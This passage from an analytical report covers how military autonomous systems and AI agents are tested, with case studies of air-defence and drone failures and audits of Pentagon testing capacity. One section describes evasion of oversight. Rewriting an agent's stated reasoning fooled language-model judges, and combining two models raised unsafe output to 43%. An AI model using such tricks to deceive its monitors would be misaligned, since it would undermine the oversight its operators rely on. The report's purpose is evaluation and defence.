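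A simulator's errors can also affect the conclusions when analysts combine different kinds of evidence. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes work for the operational test office on Bayesian methods that pool results from contractors' tests, developmental tests, simulations and operational tests. These methods start with a range of possible failure rates, each with a probability, and update the probabilities as results arrive. They make use of every flight, but someone has to decide how much weight to give the simulated ones.

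Suppose the drone completes 2,000 simulated flights and 100 real ones without a failure, and the analysts start by treating every failure rate as equally likely. If they count each simulated flight as equal to a real one, they can be 95% sure that the failure rate is below about 1 in 700. If they count each as a tenth of a real flight, the limit rises to about 1 in 100, and if they ignore the simulations, it rises to about 1 in 34. All three limits come from the same test results, and a commander who sees only "below 1 in 700" cannot tell how much that figure depends on the weight given to simulated flights.

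To save time, statisticians often fit a simpler formula to a simulator's output and use the formula to make predictions. The formula approximates the simulator, which approximates the world, so testers have to check both. The guidebook concludes that simulation should complement live testing and not replace it.

### Mixing real and simulated forces

In a live, virtual and constructive test, testers connect real equipment, people operating simulators, and forces that exist only in a computer. For example, a real drone might fly over an empty range while a computer adds a convoy to its camera feed. In the same test, a soldier might fly a second drone in a simulator while software runs the enemy's air defences. The Department of Defense guidebook advises starting with mostly computer-generated forces and adding people and real equipment as the drone matures.

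Test teams can also move the drone's software from one aircraft to another. The guidebook describes a progression from physics models to a small uncrewed aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, and then to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Mistakes cost less on a cheap aircraft, but software that steers one aircraft well may steer another badly because they turn, climb and vibrate differently.

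These mixed trials can expose problems that appear only when people and machines work together at real speed, such as an operator getting an alert too late to act on it. They also let testers stage battles that would be too dangerous or expensive with real forces. A good result shows that the software, the aircraft and the operator worked together in those scenarios, but it does not cover parts that the simulation bypassed. For example, if the computer adds lorries to the picture after it has left the camera, glare and dirt on the lens do not affect how those lorries look. The links between simulators can also introduce delays, which testers may mistake for a fault in the drone.

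### Looking for trouble on purpose

In adversarial testing, one team tries to make the drone fail. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends repeated rounds with varied attacks, including simulated enemies run by AI. Testers can automate part of the search with a program that, for example, moves a simulated camouflage net a few centimetres at a time until the drone's output changes, then runs many more tests around that point. The guidebook calls this boundary testing, and it suits neural networks because testers don't need to understand the network to find where its output changes. They do need a simulator that represents nets accurately, and they should confirm any failure in flight.

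An attack that succeeds in flight shows that the weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that this team found nothing with the tools and time it had. The guidebook cautions that testers' assumptions about an enemy may be wrong. A failed attack by a skilled team is still stronger evidence that the drone is secure than one by a weak team, so the test report should describe who attacked, what they knew about the drone and how long they had.

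Testers can also find failures by analysis, without running the system. The guidebook recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a way of looking for hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part. For every command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. They then work out what could cause each dangerous case. For the drone, they might find that an operator can cancel an attack while the screen still shows an earlier position.

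The guidebook summarises a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas in which a team used this method before flight-testing an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. One finding was that the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a human might be unsafe. This is good evidence that the mandatory reviews were not enough for that aircraft, but it is only one case, and the guidebook warns that results depend heavily on the analysts' skill. The method also does not estimate how likely each problem is.

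### Proving what engineers can write down

Testing samples a system's behaviour, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to check every case a model allows. One technique, model checking, starts with a list of the states a system can be in and the ways it can move between them. Suppose the drone has five modes (searching, following, attacking, breaking off and returning), a radio link that is up or down, and an abort order that has or has not arrived. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. The engineers write a rule, such as "the drone never starts an attack after receiving an abort order", and a program checks whether any sequence of steps can break it.

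If a sequence breaks the rule, the program shows it. For example, the drone might receive the order, lose its link, and then delete the order by clearing its message queue when it reconnects. Flight testers could easily miss this failure because it depends on exact timing. If the program finds no such sequence, the engineers can say that the rule holds in every case the model covers, which no number of test flights could establish.

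However, the proof shows only that the model follows the rule. If the real radio can deliver half a message and the model leaves that out, the real drone may still break the rule. Large systems are also harder to check because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so thirty more would turn 20 states into about 21 billion. Checking tools can treat many states as a group, but the Department of Defense guidebook warns that the computation needed still rises steeply for large systems.

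A harder problem for formal proof is that nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of how a lorry looks to a camera. Engineers can prove that the drone attacks only vehicles its network has labelled as targets, but this does not show that the labels are right. The guidebook therefore treats formal proof as one part of an assurance case and notes that it may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Formal proof is most useful for the drone's conventional code, such as the logic that handles abort orders, permissions and mode changes.

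### Recording what happened inside the software

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation" to help testers trace a mistake to its source. This means building recorders into the software to log what the sensors received, how the software represented its surroundings and how it chose an action. After an attack on the wrong vehicle, the log might show that the camera captured a bus, the network labelled it a lorry with 93% confidence, and the targeting logic then worked as designed. Engineers would then know to work on the network rather than the targeting logic.

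Testers can also use the same records to identify successes that were partly luck. The drone may have hit the right lorry even though its internal map placed the lorry 200 metres from its true position, because a later correction happened to cancel the error. A test that scores only the final result would count this as a pass, but testers who have the log can find the weakness before it causes a failure.

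But a log can show that the network was 93% confident without showing which features of the bus caused its mistake. The guidebook acknowledges that testers may need other tools to explain a network's answers, and that resources for this kind of instrumentation "are lacking". Recorders also produce large amounts of data and make the software more expensive and complex. The programme has to plan for them early, because testers cannot easily add them to a finished product whose code they don't control.

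### A monitor that can take control

With runtime assurance, a simple monitor can switch the drone to a backup, such as turning back or climbing to a safe height, so engineers don't need to understand how the whole autonomous system works. The Department of Defense guidebook calls the monitor a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that it responds to the same conditions in the same way every time. This makes it easier to test or prove correct than a neural network. The monitor also makes testing safer, because the team can try more difficult manoeuvres with less risk of losing the aircraft.

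The monitor has to act before the drone crosses a limit, so somebody must work out how early. Suppose the drone flies straight towards the edge of its permitted area at 30 metres a second, and the backup is a turn at a 45-degree bank. In still air:

- the drone covers 3 metres between checks, at ten checks a second;
- it covers another 15 metres if it takes half a second to respond;
- the turn carries it about 92 metres further forward;
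- its position may be wrong by 10 metres.

The monitor must therefore take control at least 120 metres from the edge. A wind of 10 metres a second towards the edge raises this to about 180 metres, because it pushes the drone outwards during the turn. A monitor set for still air would let the drone cross the edge in that wind. Real limits involve many such quantities, and the guidebook says that defining and checking them in flight is a significant challenge.

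A large margin has drawbacks too. The drone loses part of the area it is supposed to search, and if the monitor intervenes too often, commanders may want to switch it off. An enemy could also falsify the drone's position to trigger the backup.

The guidebook says testers can accept weaker evidence about a drone's autonomy when the drone carries a validated monitor. This is reasonable for limits the monitor can measure reliably, such as area, height, speed and time, but much less so for choosing targets. If the drone mistakes a bus for a lorry while staying within every measured limit, the monitor would not intervene. Engineers could give the monitor its own image-recognition network, but the monitor would then no longer be simple, and it might make the same mistake. Testers should therefore not accept weaker evidence that the drone attacks the right vehicles because they have evidence that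 it stays in its area.

### What is proposed for agents in command posts

Agents that plan operations or track forces are hard to test with any of these methods. Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods cannot support a broad claim that such an agent is fit for command and control. They instead propose ten narrower claims and methods that might provide evidence for each.

Some of the claims concern what an agent may do. Testers would first define a bounded role, as developers of driverless cars do when they specify the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. This is harder for a military headquarters because the enemy helps determine the conditions. Testers would also judge every step the agent takes and not just its final plan, because an agent might produce a sensible plan after consulting a database it had no permission to use. For the most serious actions, a separate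 program would check each proposed step against written rules before the agent could carry it out. This check is much like runtime assurance and has the same weakness. It can block an unauthorised order to move a unit, but it cannot easily establish that an authorised order reflects what the commander wanted.

Checking every step by hand takes a lot of work, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged. This raised the judges' rate of false positives by up to 90%. An enemy who can influence what an agent writes might also influence its test score. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploring results and deciding which ones people should examine than to certifying a system.

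Other claims concern change over time. Testers would run the agent on the same task repeatedly, with the same version, tools and starting memory, to measure how much its behaviour normally varies. If its behaviour later moved outside that range, they would replay recorded runs and change one item of memory at a time to find the cause. They would also test whether a correction reaches everything that depends on the corrected information. For example, if an officer deletes a false report of an enemy battalion, the agent should also remove the battalion from its summaries, its plans and the memory of any other agent it informed.

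The remaining claims concern teams of agents. Testers would examine each agent individually and the team as a whole. The paper cites an experiment on a non-military system in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. Testers would insert known errors where one agent hands work to another and trace how far they spread. Adding or replacing an agent would reopen the approval of the whole team.

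These proposals are plausible, but the paper is most useful as a list of experiments to run, because Richard and colleagues ran no trials and many of the methods they recommend have no results from command-and-control settings. They supplemented the literature with about a dozen interviews, choosing the participants through personal connections.

It also leaves two gaps for anyone deciding whether to use such an agent. Nobody has established how much an agent's behaviour must change before its owner should retest it, return to an earlier version or withdraw it. Nor are there criteria for adequate human supervision, such as how much an officer must understand, how much time they need to intervene and how many decisions they can review. Without these criteria, testers can confirm that an officer is present but not that the officer could stop a bad decision. The paper identifies supervision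 as the largest gap but does not assess methods for testing it, because that would require experiments with people and a reliable measure of the agent's normal performance.

### Which method finds which failure

The matrix in the Department of Defense guidebook matches test methods to broad challenges, such as safety and data, but does not rate how well each method works. Matching the methods to kinds of failure instead makes the gaps in testing easier to see.

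| Method | Failures it can detect | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Covering array of pairs | Those that one or two listed conditions reliably trigger | Those that need three conditions, happen only sometimes or depend on an unlisted factor |
| Statistical sampling | Common mistakes, with an estimate of how often they occur | Rare mistakes, and those that become common when conditions change |
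| Simulation | Mistakes in rare or dangerous situations that the models represent well | Anything caused by details that the models omit or get wrong |
| Live, virtual and constructive trials | Problems of timing, connection and handover between people and machines | Faults in real parts that the simulated inputs bypass |
| Adversarial testing | Weaknesses to the attacks that the team tries | Weaknesses to attacks that nobody on the team thinks of |
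| System-theoretic process analysis | Dangerous commands, unclear handovers and unsafe procedures | Mistakes inside a neural network, and how likely any failure is |
| Formal verification | Any breach of a written rule within the modelled logic | Wrong rules, incomplete models and mistaken recognition |
| Cognitive instrumentation | The stage at which a mistake began, and successes that were partly luck | The reason a neural network gave a particular answer |
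| Runtime assurance | Approaches to a measurable limit, in time to prevent a breach | A wrong target inside every limit, or a fault in the monitor's own sensors |
| Step-by-step review and repeated runs of agents | Forbidden steps and unusual variation | A plausible plan based on a misreading of the commander's intent |

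## What happened when approved systems failed?

A system can fail in service even when testers have already found the fault. Suppose the lorry-hunting drone attacks a bus at dusk. The right response depends on the circumstances, though headlines would report a failure in every case. If nobody had ever flown the drone near a bus at dusk, testing missed the fault, and testers need different tests. If testers had reported the problem two years earlier and the army fielded the drone anyway, more tests would not have helped, and the army needed someone with the power to repair or stop the drone. If the bus was an empty one that testers had parked on a range, the test found the fault, and the drone needs repair before anyone relies on it.

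The fullest accounts of failures in service concern two air-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot. Both can carry out much of an engagement automatically, but they use rules that engineers wrote, not a neural network trained on images. Their failures are therefore a better guide to how armed forces handle faults than to which faults a neural network will have.

### The cruiser Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, helps the crew classify them and matches weapons to targets. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

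The airliner was climbing, but a sailor on the air-defence team repeatedly announced that it was descending towards the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the radar data were accurate and that the sailor's own console would have shown the altitude rising. The officer who passed the warning to Rogers did not check the console in front of him. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, while also fighting Iranian gunboats.

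The crew had already labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter, partly because the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query and reads the coded reply, had picked up a single military reply. An operator had aimed the query at the airfield where the airliner took off, which military aircraft also used. The equipment did not move the query along with the airliner, so the reply may have come from an aircraft on the ground.

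Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis "performed as designed". That amounts to passing verification, but the design was poorly suited to the captain's task. His large screens could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on what people told him. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that it rework the displays to separate vital data from the rest.

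At least one engineer had asked for something similar more than a decade earlier. For *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) interviewed Matt Jaffe, who had served on ships with earlier systems in the Vietnam War and then worked on Aegis at its maker, RCA, in the mid-1970s. Jaffe had pressed for an indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to work out the change themselves from readings taken at different times. His managers objected that the display had little room, that more data might overload operators and that the radar's beam could make the figure unreliable. His supervisor also claimed that the Navy had never requested it. This account relies on Jaffe's memory of an argument almost fifty years earlier, but Crowe's recommendation supports his view of the display.

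The tests were unlikely to expose the problem. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, published criticisms of Aegis testing. It had finished the interviews behind them that March, so hindsight could not have shaped the criticisms much. Ding recounts that RCA's test site was on land, could not fire missiles and used a different version of the system from the fleet's. In the trials, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell from aircraft leaving the test area that an attack would soon begin. Crews who knew an attack was coming did not have to work out whether an aircraft was attacking, which was the difficulty on 3 July.

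The display was therefore a fault that testing missed, although an engineer had foreseen it. It is less certain whether a better display would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have settled the matter. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci disciplined nobody but promised modified displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

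### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army deployed Patriot batteries to shoot down ballistic missiles. On 23 March, one of them shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it, causing no casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

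In a public summary of its classified report on the system, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, found that the IFF equipment had "performed very poorly", as it already had in many training exercises. The board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to Ding, pilots feared flying in airspace that Patriots monitored because the radars so often locked on to them. He also quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that operational testers had found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Army did not correct this problem or include it in operators' training, and the system made this mistake in one of the two shootdowns.

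In the other shootdown, the Patriot classified a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile. A likely cause is that several Patriot radars near each other were following the same aircraft, which could create a false missile track. This looks more like a fault that testing missed, but the evidence is limited. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

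The batteries were also used in a different kind of war from the one their designers expected. Their procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days they faced only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. With about 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

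A very small error rate was therefore enough to kill people. If the batteries had two million chances to make this mistake, two shootdowns would amount to one mistake per million chances, which is too rare for any exercise to measure. But exercises had already revealed the weakness in the IFF equipment, and the Army could see that the equipment needed repair without knowing the error rate.

The board recommended fixing the IFF equipment, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving the links between air-defence systems and giving operators more control. According to Ding, the military later upgraded the Patriot's software and displays. The Army Research Laboratory began a project on the vigilance of Patriot crews, widened it to cover twenty years of the system's development, and ended by warning against blaming the operators too much. The board still judged the Patriot a substantial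 success against missiles, as it engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable one.

### An Aegis cruiser fires on its own side, 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg is a more recent case of known faults left in place. On the night of 21 December 2024 it fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet, whose two crew ejected and survived. The other missed a second jet by one or two plane-lengths. The Gettysburg's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), they mistook the jets for enemy cruise missiles.

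Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's 152-page investigation. The ship's IFF equipment had malfunctioned repeatedly for weeks, and the strike group had done essentially nothing about it. Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, had also degraded, and it failed for about three hours on the day of the incident. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* lists some of the symptoms, including out-of-date IFF pictures and missing displays for Mode 5, the successor to the IFF mode that performed badly in Iraq. The crew still assumed both systems were working.

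The U.S. Navy's summary attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, too little backup aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. According to The Aviationist, the Navy also spent $55 million after the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis, so the equipment evidently needed work as well. The Navy removed the ship's captain in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that the captain had failed to assess the accumulated risk in the strike group. The published version omits many of the conclusions, including those about accountability.

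### Drones and boats that failed in 2025

In 2025, reporters uncovered failures of newer systems, most of which happened during tests or exercises. Several involved Anduril, an American defence start-up that makes drones and Lattice, software for controlling autonomous machines. The main accounts are Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. A Reuters article by Jeans and DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* cover accidents with boats made by BlackSea and Saronic.

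| What happened | Kind of failure | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril's first Ghost drones in Ukraine struggled against Russian jamming | Apparently a fault that testing missed | Anduril: everyone had trouble with jamming at first, and the Ghost X, delivered in December 2023, showed that it had learned from this |
| A Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers in Germany, January 2025 | Failure during an exercise | Anduril: a rotor problem, now fixed |
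| Thirty Navy boats running Lattice rejected commands and stopped, May 2025 | Failure during an exercise | Navy: it handled the exercise safely. Anduril: test failures are an essential part of development |
| A BlackSea boat under tow accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, June 2025 | Failure during a test | Navy: an "inadvertent command" started the engine, and new safety procedures would follow. BlackSea declined to comment |
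| A BlackSea boat hit a stalled Saronic boat and vaulted over its deck, July 2025 | Failure during a test | The Navy and both makers declined to comment |
| Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Florida, one after falling 8,000 feet, November 2025 | Failure during a test | Anduril: isolated examples among hundreds of tests |

Anduril is right that good tests produce failures, and a company that never crashed a drone would probably be testing too gently. But this defence is weaker when a product is already in use, because a fault found in testing may also be present in the machines soldiers have. Anduril had described the Altius as battle-ready and said it had sent hundreds to Ukraine, and Taiwan's army had received 131 of the company's drones that year. On the day of the Florida crashes, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million. BlackSea was building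 dozens of boats a month. Nobody has said publicly whether the Altius drones in Ukraine and Taiwan share the fault behind the November crashes.

The stopped boats show how a test can expose a fault without ensuring that anyone repairs it. Stopping may be sensible for one boat that has lost contact, but thirty stopped boats were a hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them in. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration at once. The public accounts do not establish whether anyone did.

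It is also unclear how far autonomy caused these accidents. A broken rotor could also bring down a drone that a person was flying. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command that started the towed boat's engine came from a human or a technical malfunction. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both boat accidents involved software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris defended its product as safe, and there is no public finding that the company was to blame for the crash.

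No comparably documented failure from 2026 seems to have become public, but that is only weak evidence that there were none. Novelly (2026) reported in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* that a Saronic drone boat rescued the crew in June. Barrett (2026) reported in *Navy removes the head of its drone program* that in August the Navy removed the head of its robotic and autonomous systems portfolio after eight months, but a change of management is not evidence of a technical fault.

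### Did operators get a say too late?

Ding argues that accidents like those of 1988 and 2003 begin years earlier, in the way the military buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, and design, coding, testing and deployment follow in order. Operators first try the system near the end, when its basic design is too expensive to change. Ding therefore expects that confusing displays will survive, developers will not learn how crews will really use the system (as with the Patriot that failed at Dhahran in 1991), and faults that users or testers report will remain.

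He tested the argument on the Vincennes, the Patriot incidents and the 2017 collision between the destroyer John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. He chose these accidents as hard tests of his theory because other writers often use them to illustrate two rival theories. They also differ in contractor, complexity and type of hazard. In each, he looked for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known fault that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex and could not have been fixed by training. The McCain's touch-screen steering fits this description well. Crews regularly switched the touch screens off to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and the people who modernised the system had not consulted the Navy's human-factors experts. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

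Ding contrasted these failures with a success at Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the unit's flight-planning tool began to fail under the number of flights. The team fixed it within 12 hours with help from liaison officers who were in touch with the users.

One rival theory, normal accidents, holds that disasters are unavoidable in very complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for people to step in. It fits the Patriot's false missile tracks. It may also fit the Vincennes, because Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have heard about a plane that really was descending. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the danger of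 reassigning numbers automatically and at least added an alert.

The other theory is that high-reliability organisations avoid accidents by learning from failures and deferring to experienced operators, even when those operators depart from procedure. The Patriot crews were inexperienced and relied too much on the software. But Ding doubts that better crews could have done much, since they would still have had little time and poor information. British investigators estimated that the crew in the Tornado case had about one minute to decide. The McCain's captain did depart from the usual procedure by steering in backup mode, which removed safeguards.

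Ding makes a good case that decisions during development contributed to all three accidents, but his comparison cannot show how much they contributed. The waterfall method was typical of military software, and it also produced the Patriot that successfully engaged Iraqi missiles in 2003. To show that the method makes accidents more likely, he would need to compare accident rates across many systems, including those that never failed. Kessel Run is a single example of success, with a planning tool over 17 days, and Ding notes that a mistake there would have been less serious than a mistake with a weapon. All of his cases are American because he lacked access to interviewees and archives elsewhere.

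The newer cases do not all support Ding's argument. On the Gettysburg, people had known about the faulty IFF equipment for weeks, and commanders could have treated its output as unreliable without waiting for new software. Organisational culture explains their failure to do so better than how a contractor wrote the code decades earlier. Anduril says that its teams work beside users every day, which is close to what Ding recommends, but its first Ghosts still could not cope with jamming. If the company's account is right, user feedback helped it deliver an improved model afterwards. Early contact with users may be better at getting faults fixed quickly than at preventing them.

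### Why nobody can compute a failure rate

Some of the numbers needed to calculate the Patriot's error rate in 2003 are public, but the result depends heavily on what is counted. The batteries fired on nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Ding gives 25%, or 3 of 12, which seems to include the F-16 incident even though the Patriot did not fire. Measured against 41,000 friendly flights, the two shootdowns come to one in 20,500. The 18% figure matters to an officer deciding whether to let the battery fire automatically, while the rate per flight matters to a pilot who has to fly past it.

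Outsiders don't know how many times newer systems have failed or how much they have been used. Anduril told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results, and Reuters could not determine how many of its test flights had failed. A crash rate based on those hours and the two known crashes would mean little, because those are only the crashes a reporter learned of. The company's successes are just as hard to check. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, says Altius drones have destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but Ukraine's armed forces treat the effectiveness of weapons as a state secret.

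Official findings often arrive late and incomplete. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, completed a classified report on the Navy's autonomous systems in 2025 but released a public version only in June 2026 (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*). Early official accounts can also be wrong. Crowe first announced that the Iranian airliner had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor, but his own investigators found that it had been climbing inside the corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*).

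Public databases of AI incidents do not fill the gap, because they depend on the same news reports. The AI Incident Database entry for the capsized support boat is based on a single article. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* uses software to sort press coverage, and it labelled the same Reuters story an "incident" when it appeared on one news site and only a "hazard" when it appeared on another. Counting such entries mostly measures press attention. The incident register that some reformers propose would count failures better, but calculating a failure rate would also require armed forces to disclose how much they use each system.

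## Why have armed forces not closed the gaps?

Specialists had listed the main difficulties of testing autonomy by 2018, and people inside the services knew about several of the faults behind the accidents of 2003 and 2024. Some of the difficulties are scientific, but armed forces can hire testers, share a simulator between two programmes or require access to a drone's software in the contract without first solving these. Much of the evidence on why they so often don't comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which published three relevant reports on the US Department of Defense between December 2025 and October 2026.

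### Too few people with the right skills

The department has not finished defining its AI workforce, so it is hard to say how many of its testers understand AI. GAO recommended that the department set a timeline for finishing the definition. The department replied in August 2024 that it would label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 but needed more money. By September 2025 it had told GAO nothing further. GAO still listed the workforce recommendations as open in May 2026, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

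A division under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer promotes "responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, through assessment, testing and monitoring. The division has ten authorised posts, including one for an ethicist, but had filled three by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the others while the department restructured the office.

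The largest documented loss of testing expertise was deliberate. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop any function that was redundant or that the law did not require, and to cut its civilian staff. For GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), auditors compared the office before and after the order. They counted these authorised civilian posts:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
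|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Several factors contributed, so the staff cuts may not fully explain the reduction. Before the order, the four warfare teams had 62 posts for 265 programmes, or about four programmes per post. In June 2025 they had 17 posts for 173 programmes, or about ten per post, and by January 2026 the ratio had fallen to about six. The office therefore lost posts faster than programmes, although these ratios leave out military staff and contractors. The land team, which might oversee an army drone, regained only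 one of the fifteen posts it had lost.

The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortfalls would reach soldiers. The officers have an interest in the size of their own office, but they are also best placed to notice such problems. The review ran from January to June 2026, too soon to establish whether more faulty weapons had reached units.

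### Testers arrive after the important decisions

Suppose the army doesn't involve its testers until the company has finished the drone. The testers will want to have recorders inside the software, see the training data and run a simulator themselves. The army could have asked for all of this at little cost before it signed the contract, but now the company can charge extra or refuse.

For GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), auditors compared the department's test policies with four practices that they had found at leading companies:

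- involving testers early, when managers are still planning the purchase;
- testing in repeated cycles as the design develops, instead of once at the end;
- giving testers the product's digital twin, a computer model kept in step with the real thing, and its digital thread, the linked record of its design data;
- collecting feedback from users throughout.

The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of this, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, on which the department spends most of its weapons money, largely did not. The Army, Navy and Air Force had generally added nothing to the department-wide rules, and the auditors found the same gaps in the planning documents of selected weapon programmes. The department agreed with seven of the auditors' 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

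The auditors sensibly studied binding policies rather than guidance, which officials may ignore, but even binding policies do not show what managers actually do. A manager may bring testers in early without being told to, or may follow an instruction to do so by inviting them to one meeting. Comparing documents also does not show whether programmes that follow the four practices field better weapons. The audit covered weapons in general, so it may understate the problems caused by involving testers late in autonomous ones. Adding a recorder to finished software is harder than adding a gauge to a finished gun barrel.

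### Every programme builds its own simulator

A good simulation of forests, jamming and enemy lorries would be useful to dozens of programmes. But the manager of a drone programme would have to pay to make it general enough for the others, and would gain nothing when the Navy used it. Each manager spends less by buying a simulator that is just adequate for one product.

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the department supply testers and companies with common, validated simulation tools, including shared models of terrain, friendly forces and enemy threats, so that programmes stop building redundant ones. This could save many test flights. It took about 280 real flights to detect a four-point error in the simulated drone's performance at dusk, so ten programmes that each made the same check would need about 2,800. With a shared model of dusk, each programme would still have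 to check its own camera and aircraft, but they could pool their evidence about light and terrain.

The operational test office relies on a data store managed by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO has since asked Congress to consider whether the department needs its own data store. GAO also noted that the office had lost secure rooms that its staff need for work on classified programmes.

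### Principles that nobody has turned into measurements

Since February 2020 the department has required its AI to be "governable", among other things, but testers cannot score a drone on that word alone. An engineer could translate it into a requirement that the drone break off within two seconds of an abort order in at least 999 of 1,000 trials, though someone has to choose those thresholds. CNAS gives "equitability" as an example of a principle that still needs such a translation, and recommends that the officials who write the principles work with engineers and programme offices to define testable measures. It also suggests that testers share case studies, since the right measure will differ between systems.

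GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, surveyed ten Pentagon components, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one use of AI each. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, four respondents said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's broad Responsible AI tenets. Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Yet nine of the ten had set up an oversight body in their guidance or had begun to, which seems to be easier than writing testable requirements.

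Ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. The answers also date from the summer of 2025, and an official who doesn't know about a requirement may report that there isn't one.

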